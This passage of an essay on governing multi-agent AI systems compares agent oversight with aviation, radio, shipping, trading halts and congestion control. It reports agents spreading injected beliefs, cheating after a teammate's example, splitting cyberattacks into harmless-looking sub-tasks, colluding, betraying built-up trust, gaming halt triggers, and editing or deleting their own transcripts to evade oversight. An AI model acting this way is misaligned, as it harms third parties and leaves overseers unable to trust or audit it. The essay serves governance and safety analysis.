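"Separation" would need a different meaning for AI agents. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a message can reach an agent and whether the agent adopts its content. A designer can therefore separate agents by cutting links between them or by making each agent less likely to adopt the content of messages it receives.

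In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested messages designed to spread a belief, such as devotion to whales, through a team of six coding agents. The belief spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, partly because the researchers had developed the messages in a team where all the agents were connected. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

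Cutting links between agents makes it harder for them to build on each other's work. Warnings are less disruptive, but their timing matters. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning when the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already labelled it accepted.

The closest radio equivalent to a model's resistance to bad examples is probably the receiver's filter, not the distance between transmitters. Engineers can measure how much unwanted signal a filter lets through and expect that figure to stay the same. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model, and its resistance can change with the task and the wording of a label. A bad example also stays in the record until somebody removes it, whereas radio interference ends when the transmitter stops.

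### Permission that depends on meaning

Instruments can determine whether an aircraft is at 29,000 feet. A spectrum grant likewise states a place, a frequency range and a maximum power. Permission for an agent to email customers is much less exact. It covers a delivery update, but also a promise of a refund the company never offered and a message that reveals another customer's address.

Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what an owner meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while working. Another gap exists between companies, which can exchange messages in the same format and still mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised".

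Harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) cites research in which agents considered safe carried out cyberattacks by sharing innocent-looking sub-tasks. A database can calculate the total interference from many base stations in advance, but no such calculation exists for the combined purpose of 20 individually reasonable requests.

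Some authorisation failures are simpler than this. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects the limit during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. A grant that the agent had to renew before paying would have prevented this.

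For the harder cases, it is best to control what a message can cause, as a spending limit does, instead of trying to define every acceptable message. Reid and colleagues suggest protecting personal data by giving the agent only placeholders, such as a code in place of a date of birth, so that it has no real details to reveal. A separate program then fills in the details that the recipient may see.

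This doesn't stop an agent from lying or making promises. To prevent that, its owner has to narrow its job, perhaps to giving standard answers or sorting insurance claims. The permission then becomes nearly as clear as a flight clearance, but the agent loses much of the flexibility that made it useful.

### Who gains from breaking a rule

If two airliners collide, both crews are likely to die, so neither pilot gains by disobeying a rule that sets which aircraft climbs and which descends. An AI agent's owner, however, may gain a good deal by ignoring a limit on the agent, and the agent can't die in any accident that results.

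*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Clearances mainly address miscoordination, where all the agents want to avoid the failure but need a common plan to do so. Rationing and auctions can settle some conflicts over who gets a resource. None of these mechanisms does much about collusion, in which agents coordinate successfully in a way that harms someone else. Reid and colleagues note that the firm whose agent colludes usually benefits, so it has little reason to look for collusion.

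Even good records may not show that an agent will cheat later. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that build trust over many deals and betray it when the stakes are highest. An agent could build a perfect reputation by earning £5 honestly on each of 100 deals, then steal £10,000 on the next.

Shared danger makes rules much easier to enforce, but it isn't essential. Radio regulation is better than air traffic control at dealing with people who aren't endangered by breaking the rules. The driver who jammed phones near Tampa was in no danger from the interference, so the FCC relied on detection and a fine. In aviation, drone operators risk only their machines, and even airlines hid cancellations when reporting them meant losing landing slots.

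*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that an agent needs computing to pursue any goal, so whoever controls its resources has some influence over its choices. An authority could therefore punish an agent by withholding computing, even if the agent doesn't care about fines. But Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, points out that such sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. An agent that exists for ten minutes loses nothing from a ban that starts tomorrow. Rewarding good behaviour with extra computing also lets an agent run more copies of itself, which could make a later betrayal worse. Until agents have lasting interests that are easier to predict, it seems safer to penalise their owners.

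### Rules without a sovereign

Countries can enforce rules in their airspace because aircraft must physically enter it and treaties specify whose rules apply. On open agent networks, according to Reid and colleagues, nobody has the authority to make every company that runs agents give them identities, keep their messages understandable to people, or shut them down.

Aviation also started without this authority. The Chicago Convention came 41 years after the first powered flight. Agents run on computers in particular countries, and their owners are subject to those countries' laws. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already recognises risks from interactions between agents. Neither the treaty nor the code is close to being a system for allocating shared resources.

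Private networks may provide some authority sooner. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders can authorise an agent to make purchases, and the shop and the banks can each recognise that an agent made the transaction. A payment network can bind firms in many countries without a new treaty because shops must follow its rules to accept its cards. However, that authority covers only activities that require a payment, so it doesn't extend to an agent that copies data or floods a free service.

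### Where agents are easier to govern

An air traffic controller can tell a pilot to stop climbing but can't stop the aircraft, whereas a gateway between an AI agent and a service can block the agent's commands. In Ghoroghi's plan for buildings where owners, tenants and suppliers each have agents, a separate program checks commands and stops forbidden ones before they reach the equipment.

Checking requests one at a time isn't enough when they draw on a shared reserve. Suppose a building can spare 100 kilowatts and five agents each want 30 kilowatts to charge a vehicle. The gateway can safely approve the first three requests but must refuse the other two, so agents have a reason to ask before they need the power. Ghoroghi therefore says that the gateway also needs a rule for allocating what is left. The gateway can also be wrong about the building, and blocking a heating command doesn't guarantee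 the right temperature. Somebody has to audit the gateway's decisions, and the equipment needs a safe setting to return to after a refusal.

Digital records can capture every message and its exact time, whereas accident investigators often have to work out what a crew saw or heard. But agents must not be able to alter these records. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that agents found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. A company's logs also usually cover only its own systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that tracing a chain of failures across firms requires knowing which agent acted for whom.

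Unlike a mid-air collision, some of an agent's mistakes can be reversed. A programmer can usually remove a bad change from a repository in minutes. But Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can't reverse its agent's action alone once another firm has shipped goods or received private data. They suggest a waiting period before large deals take effect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) similarly proposes giving agents less freedom when their decisions are important or hard to reverse.

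Researchers can also copy agents and run whole populations of them in simulation, which they can't do with pilots. These simulations are useful because tests of single agents can miss the main risk. From lone agents, for example, Vaid would have estimated a cheating rate of only 7%. But a firm can't copy its competitors' agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms test their agents together in a shared environment or, if they can't, test against plausible substitutes, which is less realistic.

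### Ships, stock exchanges and the internet

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, summarises proposals that followed a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The proposals are agent identities, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. None of these directly allocates a scarce resource. The memo's comparisons include financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems. Its emphasis fits the risks from influence and bad incentives better than an analogy with crowded airspace does.

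Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, two of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff, had earlier compared agents to ships. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed, and crews follow common rules about who gives way. This system works on the high seas, where no country is sovereign, with support from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Ships are therefore a better model than airliners for networks without a controller. But space at sea is easy to measure, and crews share the danger of a collision. Others can also tell where a ship is heading from its course, but they can't tell what an agent will do next from its identifier. Crews can also hide by switching off the transmitter or falsifying its signal.

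American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. An exchange can do this without knowing who caused the fall or whether any trade broke a rule. A halt also keeps traders from reacting to each other's trades for a while. Halts work even if every trader is selfish, as long as the exchange controls access.

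A trading halt adapted for agents could pause a shared service when the rate of requests or spending rises sharply. Reid and colleagues want the triggers kept secret so that agents can't game them, although exchanges publish theirs and honest users need some idea of when a service might stop. Halts would be less effective against the cheating in Vaid's networks. An exchange can always measure the price that triggers a halt, but a system that could reliably detect cheating would probably have rejected it already.

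Borrowing controls from finance would also take more work than the comparison suggests. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the AI trading schemes it examined lack controls that are mandatory for algorithmic trading, and nobody has published checks for agents that implement those legal duties.

Internet congestion control needs even less authority. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40 because senders kept overloading the network. The solution was for each computer to increase its sending rate slowly and halve it when data went missing.

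Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 100 and start at 80 and 20. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, then increase them equally until the link is full again at 65 and 35. After another cycle they reach 57.5 and 42.5. The gap halves each time, so they approach equal shares even though neither has any information about the other.

This is the best of the three models for overloaded online services, and HiveMind and CONCUR already use versions of it. It spread without a treaty largely because a few organisations wrote the networking software that most computers used. Similarly, a few companies supply much of the software that runs agents, so a good default setting could reach most agents quickly.

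A sender can still cheat by refusing to slow down. If the link divides capacity equally among connections, an owner with ten connections gets about 91% of it when competing against an owner who has one. Congestion control also doesn't depend on what a message contains, so it handles a stolen customer list the same way as a weather forecast.
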